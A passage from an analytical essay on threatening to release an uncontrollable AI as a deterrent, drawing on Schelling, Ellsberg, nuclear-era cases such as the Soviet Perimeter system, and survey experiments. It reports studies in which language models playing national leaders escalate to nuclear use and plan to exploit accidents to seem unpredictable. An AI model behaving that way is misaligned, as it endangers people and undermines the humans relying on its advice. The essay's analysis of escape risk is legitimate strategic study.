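The rival can also raise the risk. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose its strikes mainly for the risk they conveyed to Soviet leaders, not for the targets they destroyed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this was flawed because the Soviets might answer three American weapons with six, and the Americans would reply with twelve, until one side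 decided that a full first strike made more sense. In the AI case, each new connection the president opened would give the rival another reason to bomb the computing centre before the next connection was made.

### How much risk is enough

A simple calculation shows how large the risk has to be. Suppose that the rival gains G from a successful attack, loses L if its attack leads to catastrophe, and gets nothing either way if it stays at home. Let r be the chance that an attack leads to catastrophe. On average, attacking is then worth

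(1 − r) × G − r × L.

This is negative, so that the rival does better to stay at home, when

r > G / (G + L).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk. Schelling reached the same result in a slightly different form. He set the target's gain from defiance at 1 and its loss from punishment at X, and found that the chance of punishment must exceed 1/(1 + X) to deter it.

An attack ends in catastrophe only if the AI gets out and its release is catastrophic. The probability of this is r = p × h, where p is the chance that an attack leads to release and h is the chance that a release is catastrophic.

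Suppose G is 10 and L is 990. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters, and here the rival considers the catastrophe 99 times as bad as the conquest is good. The critical risk is 10/1,000, or 1%. If the rival thinks that release would follow an attack half the time (p = 50%) and would be catastrophic one time in five (h = 20%), then r is 10%. This is ten times the critical risk, so the rival does not attack.

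| What the rival believes | p | h | r | Average value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president might go through with it | 50% | 20% | 10% | −90 |
| The president will almost certainly back down | 5% | 20% | 1% | 0 |
| Release is automatic | 100% | 20% | 20% | −190 |
| The AI is probably harmless | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | +5 |

In the second row, the rival is 95% sure that the president will back down, and it still gains nothing by attacking. The main reason to take an AI doomsday threat seriously is that when the loss is enormous, the threat can deter even a rival that almost entirely disbelieves it. If L were ten times larger, the critical risk would fall to about 0.1%.

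These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured p or h for a real AI, and a small change in the rival's estimates can reverse the answer. The rival's motives matter just as much. A government that thought its survival depended on the invasion might put G at 330 instead of 10, which would raise the critical risk to 25%. The formula also assumes that leaders weigh tiny chances of huge losses in proportion, but some might treat a 1% risk as no risk.

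Some opponents will attack whatever the risk. Slantchev works through a case in which a defender faces a challenger who may be weak or tough. A weak challenger backs down only if resistance carries more than an 80% risk of war, and a tough one never backs down. The more likely the challenger is to be tough, the less risk of war the defender should accept on the chance that the challenger is weak. If resisting means certain war, the defender should give in once it thinks the challenger is more than 80% likely to be tough. Threatening a risk of war instead raises that threshold only to about 83%.

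The gain is so small because war in Slantchev's model is not much worse for the challenger than backing down. An AI catastrophe is far worse than calling off an invasion, so a much smaller risk would stop most rivals. But no level of risk deters leaders who have made up their minds, and the holder would suffer the catastrophe too.

### Ellsberg's four techniques

Most steps the president can take to strengthen the threat are meant to change p. In his March 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four main ways to make a costly threat plausible enough to work.

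The first way to make the threat credible is for the threatener to bind himself irrevocably. The president could install an automatic trigger and send the engineers away. But people usually prove they can't turn back by doing something physical, such as burning a bridge, and software is easy to change. The rival may suspect that the president has kept a password, or that the programmer who wrote the trigger could disable it in an afternoon. A sealed mechanical switch would be more convincing than code, although someone could still cut its power.

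Another method is to put up a forfeit, something valuable that the president will lose if the threat turns out to be empty. Governments often stake their reputation, but Slantchev says that this works only if they care enough about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. Reputation is a weak forfeit for the president because a defeated government may not exist next year, and after a global catastrophe nobody will reward it for having kept its word. A president might promise to resign if the threat proved empty, but losing the war would probably end the presidency anyway.

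Ellsberg's third technique is to make the victim unsure of what would be rational for the threatener. An AI suits this better than a bomb because its effects are less certain. The president might believe that the AI would spare the holder's own cities, or that it would cripple the rival's army before doing much else. Even if wrong, such beliefs could make release look attractive, and the rival would have to guess at them too.

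The last technique is to appear irrational or, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, to be irrational. Pauly and McDermott describe how President Nixon tried to persuade North Vietnam that he was mad enough to use nuclear weapons. In 1969 he sent eighteen armed B-52 bombers towards Soviet airspace. Vietnamese officials concluded that he was pretending. One later recalled that Nixon could not have a big stick, because he was steadily withdrawing American troops. A president who had seemed calm and calculating for years would find it just as hard to seem convincingly mad in the week of an invasion.

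A leader who convinces a rival that he is mad enough to release the AI makes his threat believable, but the rival would then doubt his promise to keep the AI confined if the troops stay at home.

Ellsberg doubted that logic could settle such contests, because the losses and risks exist in people's minds. He called successful blackmail an art. The critical-risk formula likewise gives the right decision for someone with a given set of beliefs, but can't predict what the rival will believe.

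### Why bluffing pays

If a threat can deter a rival who almost entirely disbelieves it, governments have a reason to bluff. Suppose the rival thinks that only one in ten governments making this threat really has a dangerous AI ready for release. If the base figures apply to the genuine ones, r falls from 10% to 1%, which is exactly the critical risk, so the rival would still gain nothing by attacking. A bluff might require no more than a television broadcast and a guarded building that uses a lot of electricity.

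The lie becomes less useful as more governments tell it. If the rival came to think that only one threat in twenty was genuine, r would fall to 0.5% and the rival would expect to gain by attacking. A government that really had the AI would then be in the greatest danger, because the rival would take it for another liar and invade.

The rival can't safely use trial and error to find out whether a threat is a bluff. If it invades a state that turns out to be bluffing, it learns something about that state but little about the next one. Slantchev qualifies the usual advice to look tough. When everyone knows that a country stands up to threats, only a determined opponent will threaten it, so the country has more reason to believe the threats it receives. As a result, it may give way more often than its reputation suggests.

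A short essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, points out that someone who expects the victim not to give in has no reason to make a threat. The rival could therefore announce that it will ignore all AI doomsday threats. But the announcement, like the threats, may not be credible, because the president knows how much the rival stands to lose by ignoring an actual threat.

### Proving it without losing it

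A government that really has such an AI wants to prove it isn't bluffing, but any proof may also help a rival disable the system. Showing inspectors the computing centre would reveal its location to the rival's air force. Explaining how the trigger works would let the rival's engineers look for ways to cut its cables or feed its sensors a false signal that all is well. Letting foreign experts test the AI would show them how it behaves and might help them stop it. Publishing the model's files would prove that it exists, but anyone with enough computers could then release it.

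With the base figures, an attack carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the rival needs to get that below 1% for attacking to be worthwhile. If it began the war by bombing the computing centre, the raid would have to prevent release more than nine times out of ten. The rival could hardly hope for that without knowing where the centre is, but it might if it had a map from an inspection visit.

Slantchev explains that vulnerable weapons make a crisis more dangerous because the enemy is tempted to strike first and the owner is tempted to use them before losing them. Each side then fears that the other will act out of fear. A president who had just revealed the site might mistake a routine flight near the border for the start of a raid and order the AI's release even though no troops had crossed it.

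The nuclear powers partly solved this problem by proving they had weapons without revealing where every weapon was. They dispersed their missiles, hardened the silos and put some weapons on hard-to-find submarines. The holder of the AI could try something similar by letting neutral inspectors study one copy while hiding others. But the rival would have to trust that the hidden copies existed and that the holder had the computers needed to run them.

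Inspections would help an attacker, so a president who really has the AI has a good reason to refuse them, and a president who is bluffing can give the same reason. The rival therefore learns very little from a refusal and must rely on other evidence, such as how many advanced chips the country has bought and how good its researchers are.

### Whether chance can replace choice

Pauly and McDermott object that Schelling's theory leaves out the people who make the decisions. After an accident in a nuclear crisis, a leader still has to choose whether to escalate. Even if a bomb goes off by mistake, a nuclear war does not begin until someone fires back. In the climbing story, a climber who slips is likely to land on a ledge a little way down and can then decide whether to climb back up. If jumping from the top is irrational, so is jumping from the ledge. So chance events alone do not explain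 why anyone should fear a nuclear threat.

They trace the missing danger to human psychology and describe three sources of risk. The first is accidents, which put leaders under pressure to respond. The second is failures of self-control, when leaders panic, lose their temper or misread a false alarm. The third is a loss of control over other people, such as a commander who has advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, and the wish for revenge can lead them to retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A threat can therefore be credible even if the leader is still free not to carry it out, because nobody can be certain what a frightened or furious leader will do.

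A president known to be vengeful could therefore more easily threaten to order the release. Pauly and McDermott note that governments sometimes openly appeal to revenge. In 1991, the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq that the American people would demand vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons.

Pauly and McDermott's objection is weaker against a threat to loosen an AI's confinement. They make an exception for a "preexisting doomsday machine", and an AI on the point of escape resembles one. An accidental nuclear explosion is a disaster, but it leads to world war only if people make further decisions. An uncontrollable AI's escape may itself be the catastrophe, and the president may have no chance to reconsider. The president does choose beforehand how far to relax the confinement, but Pauly and McDermott give reasons to worry about that decision too. Leaders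 tend to overestimate their control over events, so a president might think the AI much safer than it was.

Their article describes a historical threat to lose control that ended badly. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged the British in Fort William Henry, in what is now New York State. He warned them that once his guns opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. The allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. The weak control Montcalm had used as a threat also prevented him from keeping his side of the bargain.

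The president could end up in the same position. The more convincingly the president shows that the AI is hard to contain, the less the rival can rely on the president's promise to contain it.

Pauly and McDermott built their theory for crises between two countries that each have nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. The holder has no such force, so applying their theory here is an extrapolation. They also report that some scholars think deliberate threats of this kind are rare, because leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. They reply that those scholars are looking in the wrong place, because chance can enter a crisis even when leaders try to keep it out.

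### Automatic release compared with release by order

An automatic trigger removes the president's last-minute choice, and survey experiments on automated nuclear retaliation test whether people find that more convincing. In the formula, automation raises p. If the rival thought the president would release the AI half the time, a reliable trigger would raise p from 50% to 100% and r from 10% to 20%. Since an r of 1% was already enough to deter the rival, the increase adds very little deterrence. With h at 20%, automation makes a real difference only when the rival puts p below 5%, meaning it is nearly certain that the president would back down.

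Schelling considered commitments that include a deliberate lottery and found that the best threat barely exceeds the minimum needed to deter. The president could build a trigger with only a one-in-ten chance of releasing the AI if there is an invasion (p = 10%). If h is 20%, r would be 2%, still twice the critical risk. If deterrence failed, the chance of catastrophe would be one-fifth of what it was at p = 50%.

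A threat with such a thin margin depends on both sides having similar estimates of the risk. If the rival thought only one release in twenty would be catastrophic, r would be 0.5% and the rival would invade. A cautious president would want a wider margin, but that would raise the chance of catastrophe if the rival attacked anyway. The president would also have to prove that the lottery is real, because the rival can't tell a one-in-ten trigger from a dummy by looking at it.

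Automatic systems can fail in either a safe or a dangerous direction. Slantchev describes how American bombers on alert flew to waiting points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an order to attack, so a broken radio would have prevented an attack. A trigger that releases the AI when it loses contact with the capital fails in the dangerous direction, because a power cut could set it off. The president could instead require a signal to release the AI, but then the rival might prevent release by destroying the transmitter.

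A government can also claim to have automated its response without doing so. Slantchev recalls that Khrushchev said Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. Such a claim is easy to make, and the listener can't disprove it. A president could announce an automatic trigger but secretly keep control of the decision. If the rival believed the announcement, the president would get most of the deterrence and could still ignore a false alarm. If the rival found out, p would again depend on the rival's view of the president's nerve.

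For a holder like the one in the base example, releasing the AI only on a person's order is less dangerous than automating the release. The threat already deters without automation, and a person can notice that an apparent invasion is a lost patrol. The case for automation is strongest for a government whose threats nobody believes, or one that expects to be killed in the first hour of the war.

### Deterrence in a race to advanced AI

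*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about shared catastrophe. It models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the AI is safe, but both countries suffer the same ruin if it is unsafe.

Suppose that a country loses 10 by deploying the AI, that the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and that ruin would make each country lose 1,000. Whichever country deploys, both face an expected loss of 200 from ruin, so that loss doesn't affect whether leading is better than following. Leading is better if the prize is worth more than 12.5, since an 80% chance of 12.5 offsets the 10 lost by deploying. But a country expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 262.5. In the range between these figures,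 which Tan calls the "suicide region", each country rushes to deploy although it expects to lose by it. If the prize is worth 100, for example, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200.

Making the catastrophe worse does not help. If the loss from ruin is 2,000, the second figure rises to 512.5 while the first stays at 12.5, so the suicide region grows.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so the prospect of catastrophe counts only against attacking, and a worse catastrophe makes an attack less attractive. This depends on a credible second strike, meaning the victim can still retaliate after being hit. Tan argues that the AGI race has no equivalent, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

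The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If waiting encouraged the other country to wait as well, the follower's expected loss of 200 would disappear, along with much of the reason to rush. Tan discusses an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That model concerns the choice before a race begins, while Tan's concerns a race already under way. Tan also assumes that both countries are equally exposed to ruin, which may not be true.

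In the border crisis, the rival can avoid the catastrophe by staying at home, provided that the AI really does stay confined. Let q be the chance that it gets out anyway. The critical risk then becomes

(G + q × L) / (G + L).

With the base figures and q at 5%, the critical risk rises from 1% to about 6%. With q at 10%, it rises to about 11%, so the president's 10% threat no longer deters. This is another form of Tan's cancellation. If the catastrophe is just as likely whether or not the rival attacks, its size gives the rival no reason to hold back. And if bombing the computing centre would make an escape less likely, a larger catastrophe gives the rival a stronger reason to attack.

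A releasable AI could in principle supply the second strike that Tan's AGI race lacks. A losing country could threaten to release its own uncontrollable system if the leader deployed AGI. The leader could then avoid that danger by waiting, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again to its decision.

The threat can deter only if the losing country's older AI would survive the leader's first move. That is doubtful if the leader's AGI is as dominant as Tan assumes, since it might find and disable the older AI within hours, or defeat it after its release. The threat is therefore more plausible before the leader deploys its AGI, or when the leader is only slightly ahead.

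Tan considers a losing country that deploys an unsafe AGI "in self-defense" when it learns that its rival is about to win. Tan treats this as a source of instability and does not ask whether fear of it might make the leading country hold back. A leading country that expected such a move might slow down, but it might also hide its progress and finish sooner. Secrecy would defeat the threat, because the losing country can't respond to a deployment it hasn't noticed.

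## Survey experiments and simulated crises

An automatic trigger should make a threat easier to believe, because no leader has to decide to carry it out. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea for nuclear weapons in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), which reports three survey experiments in which members of the British public and Parliament responded to an imaginary Russian threat. The experiments did not involve releasing an AI, but they come closer to testing the president's threat than any other published work.

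### A Russian threat over Estonia

Respondents read a story set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. He says that at the first sign of either, Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries.

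Some respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it instead, and that Russia's AI systems would launch the weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

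All respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing the line.

In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part. Automation raised their average estimate of the likelihood of deliberate nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and of accidental use by over 13. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%, but more than 40% of each group still wanted Britain to cross it.

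The wording of that survey may have exaggerated the contrast, since a real automated system might include an override. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore removed the sentences about who would make the final decision from a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more believable. People also seemed somewhat more willing to back down, but that difference could have been due to chance.

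In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read the milder wording. Because there were so few, each MP read both versions in random order. Automation made them about nine points less likely to support crossing the line but barely changed their estimate of the chance of nuclear use. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, gives the exact averages.

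| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up about 12 points | Up | No clear change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Chance of accidental use if it does not | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change (26.3% to 28.2%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No clear change | Down about 9 points |

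The 2025 paper also shows that automation mattered less to the MPs than hearing an explicit nuclear threat. They had first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, adding a human-controlled nuclear threat moved them 0.39 points towards backing down, and automating that threat moved them only another 0.18. If the rival's leaders reacted the same way, the president would gain more by stating the threat explicitly than by installing an automatic trigger.

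### Why the MPs backed down

It is odd that the MPs gave way to a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, so they may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if he probably does not exist, because the possible loss from being wrong is infinite.

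The comparison is imperfect because the MPs already thought there was a 38.5% chance of nuclear use when Putin kept control. Anyone who wanted to avoid nuclear war whatever the consequences would have given in to both threats. For uncertainty to explain the difference, the MPs must have disliked unclear odds in themselves, as well as bad odds.

The other explanation is that an MP who abandons Estonia has to justify it to voters, and an unprecedented computer-controlled threat might be a better excuse than the kind of threat everyone expected from Putin. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

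The accident estimates make the result even stranger. With Putin in control, the MPs thought there was a 38.5% chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line and a 26.3% chance even if it didn't. Crossing the line therefore added about 12 percentage points of risk, compared with about 11 under the automated system. If the MPs had weighed only the extra danger of helping Estonia, automation would have given them no new reason to hold back. Among the public in 2023, too, fear of an accident rose about as much as fear of deliberate use.

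Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the threatener, since brinkmanship works by making people feel that disaster is possible. But this fear gives the target a reason to yield only if yielding makes an accident less likely, for instance because the threatener then switches the system off. The president's threat depends on the same kind of assurance.

### What carries over to an AI

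The experiments are most relevant to the choice between release by order and automatic release. They suggest that an automatic trigger would make some people more cautious, but not most. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) later described the shifts of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The experiments did not test anything like a loosened hold, in which nobody decides on release and the danger grows from day to day.

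The respondents also knew much more than the president's rival would, because intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and the automated system. Schwartz and Horowitz think that some respondents still suspected a bluff, but nobody had a reason to doubt that the system existed. In the later article, they acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that it had automated its weapons. The president would struggle for much the same reasons, and would have to prove both that the trigger works and that there is a dangerous AI behind it.

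Respondents also already knew what a nuclear weapon does. The surveys measured p, the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, but did not need to measure h, the chance that doing so would be catastrophic. For an AI, h might be the main point of dispute. More uncertainty could make people more cautious, as it may have done with the MPs, or lead them to dismiss the scenario as science fiction.

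Putin's threat was also much smaller than the president's. Schwartz and Horowitz had him threaten to use at least one nuclear weapon. They avoided the kind of threat the president is making because they thought a massive attack might seem inherently less believable, given that NATO could retaliate. Russia also has a large nuclear arsenal, a history of nuclear threats and, in Perimeter, some experience of automating them. A mid-sized state without nuclear weapons would start with a less dangerous reputation.

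The president has an easier task than Putin in one respect, because threats are more believable when they defend the holder's own territory, and Putin was trying to protect a conquest. The later article suggests that claims of automation might also be more convincing from a government that is losing a war, or from an autocratic one known to distrust its own army. The president's government is losing once the rival's troops have broken through, but the threat has to work before then.

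Finally, the MPs were deciding whether to rescue an ally from an invasion, whereas the rival's leaders would be deciding whether to launch one. They might care much more about winning because they planned the war themselves. Or they might find it easier to back down, because an army that has not crossed the border can go home and its government can say the troops were only on exercise. In that case, they would have less need of the excuse that an automated threat may have given the MPs.

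### A direct test

A survey could test the president's threat directly. Respondents would imagine they were citizens of the stronger state, whose army was waiting at the border. A control group would read about the crisis without any AI threat. Everyone else would read one of three versions of the president's broadcast, in which the AI would be released on the president's order, by an automatic trigger, or through engineers loosening their hold on it a little every day.

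The researchers would also randomly vary the evidence and the expected harm. Half of the respondents who read about the AI would learn that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed its existence, and the other half would have only the president's word. Separately, half would read that experts expected the damage to last a few months, and half that it might never end. If 1,200 people read the broadcast, 400 would see each form of release, about as many as saw each version of Putin's threat in 2023. Another 400 could form the control group.

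Respondents would estimate how likely the AI would be to get out if the army crossed the border, how likely it would be to get out even if the army stayed at home, and how likely its release would be to cause a catastrophe. Asking about these separately would show which doubt matters most. Respondents would then choose between invading, holding back, and bombing the computing centre first. The bombing option is essential because a threat that only persuaded people to start the war with an air raid would have failed.

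The survey could also help explain why the MPs backed down. Respondents would give a best guess and a range for each estimate. If uncertainty is the explanation, the automatic trigger should produce wider ranges, and people with wide ranges should be more inclined to hold back. To test the political explanation, the researchers could tell half of the respondents that their government could call off the invasion without anyone finding out. If that explanation is right, automation should make less difference to this group, because a government doesn't need an excuse for a secret retreat.

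The worst result for the president would be that people who had only the president's word for the AI were as ready to invade as people who had heard no threat. If people thought the president was probably bluffing but held back anyway, that would be the most worrying result for everyone else, because it would show other governments that bluffing works. Even a clear result would have limits, because people answering a questionnaire are not under attack, have no generals in the room and will not be blamed for the outcome. Officials and military officers would make better respondents, and because few would take part, each could read several versions, as the MPs did.

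### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied nuclear threats by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The two powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

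On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models escalated readily. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use, and 76% of the games reached the level of threats against cities. The threats seldom worked, with opponents stepping down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level moves. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but neither side in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one.

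In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it won 75% of the time, and its typical peak of escalation rose from moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward to threatening cities. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) singles out this change as one of the findings most relevant to policy. If the president or the rival consulted such a model during the border crisis, advice that had seemed cautious in peacetime exercises might become much more aggressive as the deadline approached.

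The models also considered how to use accidents. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the move. After one such accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it an opening. Gemini planned to exploit one of its accidents in the same way. This reasoning resembles Schelling's, but it did not make opponents in these games any more likely to concede.

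### How the rules encouraged escalation

The design of the games may explain much of the escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so one side could destroy the other's cities and win. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, they told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

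The forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the accident rule. Nuclear-level moves had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and accidents never made a move milder. There were 46 accidents. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident replaced a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2, and both games ended before the model could respond. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

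Payne also argues that threats can speed up a conflict when each side finds the other credible. When Claude played against itself, both sides rated each other highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could be due to the models' tendencies or to luck.

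Models behave quite differently when there is no game to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

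The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that this need not be bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. For three of the eight models, the rate rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the question added that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. A model advising the president might therefore be more likely to recommend an extreme threat than the same model advising the rival. Its advice might also change if the president asked again, because models asked the same escalation question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

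### Models are not leaders

None of this is much evidence of how human leaders would respond to the president's threat. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games played by language models provide data about language models. A war game is useful because its human players bring their own experience, institutional habits and tolerance for risk, and can explain afterwards why they acted as they did.

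They also suggest why models escalate so easily. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that never become training data. A model may therefore have learned how leaders talk about nuclear war but not how they make decisions about it.

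Payne accepts that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and says that simulations need to be checked against what is known about human reasoning. He cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers.

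Payne's games are also a limited guide to the president's threat because they did not test whether a weaker state could deter a stronger one by threatening a disaster that both would share. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but no move by one side was certain to bring disaster on both. A model that struck first could win, whereas a released AI would endanger everyone. Both players also had nuclear weapons from the start.

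Simulations could still help researchers prepare for a test on people. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI is more useful for mapping the many ways a crisis could unfold than for predicting which one will happen. Thousands of simulated border crises might reveal moves that researchers had overlooked, such as an offer by the rival to let neutral engineers guard the AI. Researchers would then need human players to find out whether anyone would make or accept such an offer.

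*Out of the Loop* describes war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which military officers, officials and academics from around the world faced a nuclear crisis. Many players who knew of a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. If the rival's leaders behaved similarly, they might try to hack an automatic trigger. The president could not safely assume they would fail, and neither side could be sure the attempt would not set off the trigger.

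## The nuclear record: automatic retaliation and threats by weaker states

Governments have designed automatic systems for nuclear retaliation, and weaker states have used nuclear threats to deter stronger ones. These cases are only analogies for the president's threat. The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic trigger, and Pakistan's position is most like that of the AI's holder.

### How Perimeter worked

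Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that their country could strike back even if an American attack had killed its leaders. Many people call it the Dead Hand, though some former officials use that name only for a fully automatic version. It came into service in 1985, according to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on it. His account fits fairly well with two others, Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Together they suggest this sequence:

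1. In peacetime the system was off, and Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If leaders suspected an attack, they could send a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order and allowed a reserve command post to give one under certain conditions. The leaders had not yet ordered a launch, so they could take this step fairly readily.
3. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
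4. If the sensors found any, the equipment checked for a working link to the General Staff, the military high command. If a link survived and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone senior was still alive to decide.
5. If every link was dead, authority to launch passed to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
6. If they went ahead, command missiles took off and flew over the country's missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting launch codes. The surviving nuclear missiles then fired without any help from their local crews.

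On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart without understanding that this was a test of the last step. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first missile had relayed a launch order to the second.

### Who made the last decision

Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether Perimeter, once switched on, could launch missiles without a human order. In December 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer that sensors would trigger the launch and nobody had to push a button. Someone had to switch the system on first, which would happen only in a crisis. Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the chief of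 the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Both interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

Most of the later evidence supports Surikov. Podvig reports that Soviet documents show leaders discussing an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the idea lacked support and the system never ran that way. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation, judged it too risky to let computers decide, and put three or four officers in the bunker instead.

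It is unclear whether those officers would have held back. Yarynich stressed that they "can" launch, not that they must. But Thompson points out that they would have been soldiers trained to follow checklists, sitting underground with every sign that their country had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done in their place, Yarynich could not say.

Perimeter was like the version of the president's threat in which the AI is released by order, with the order delegated in advance. The Soviet Union had a design for automatic release and a strong reason to want it, but still kept people in charge. This is only one case, and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads to fall back on, so a president with only one AI and an enemy army at the border might choose differently.

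### Why build it, and why hide it

Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", a strike that would kill them before they could respond. Hoffman says American officials encouraged this fear. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put the Soviet leadership on the target list, and the Pentagon leaked that part. A few years later the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in Germany. The Kremlin thought these missiles could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

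Yarynich and another former official told Thompson that Perimeter was also meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who received an ambiguous radar warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, rather than fire at once for fear of losing the chance. If the warning turned out to be a flock of geese, he could switch the system off again.

By the same reasoning, the president has an argument for an automatic trigger besides deterring the rival. A president who fears that bombers will destroy the computing centre may be tempted to release the AI at the first rumour of a raid. A reliable trigger would remove that temptation, but only if the trigger and the AI could survive the raid. Soviet engineers put their command missiles in silos hardened against nuclear blasts, whereas few computing centres could survive a conventional bomb.

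Perimeter could have done little to deter the United States, because the Soviets told almost nobody about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. The Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator at the time had not heard of it either. Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake. Both he and Thompson suggest that the Soviets worried the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Inspections pose the same problem for the president.

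According to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), however, the United States found out about Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, the system did influence American policy. But the paper does not say when this happened, and its account is hard to reconcile with Shultz's ignorance of Perimeter.

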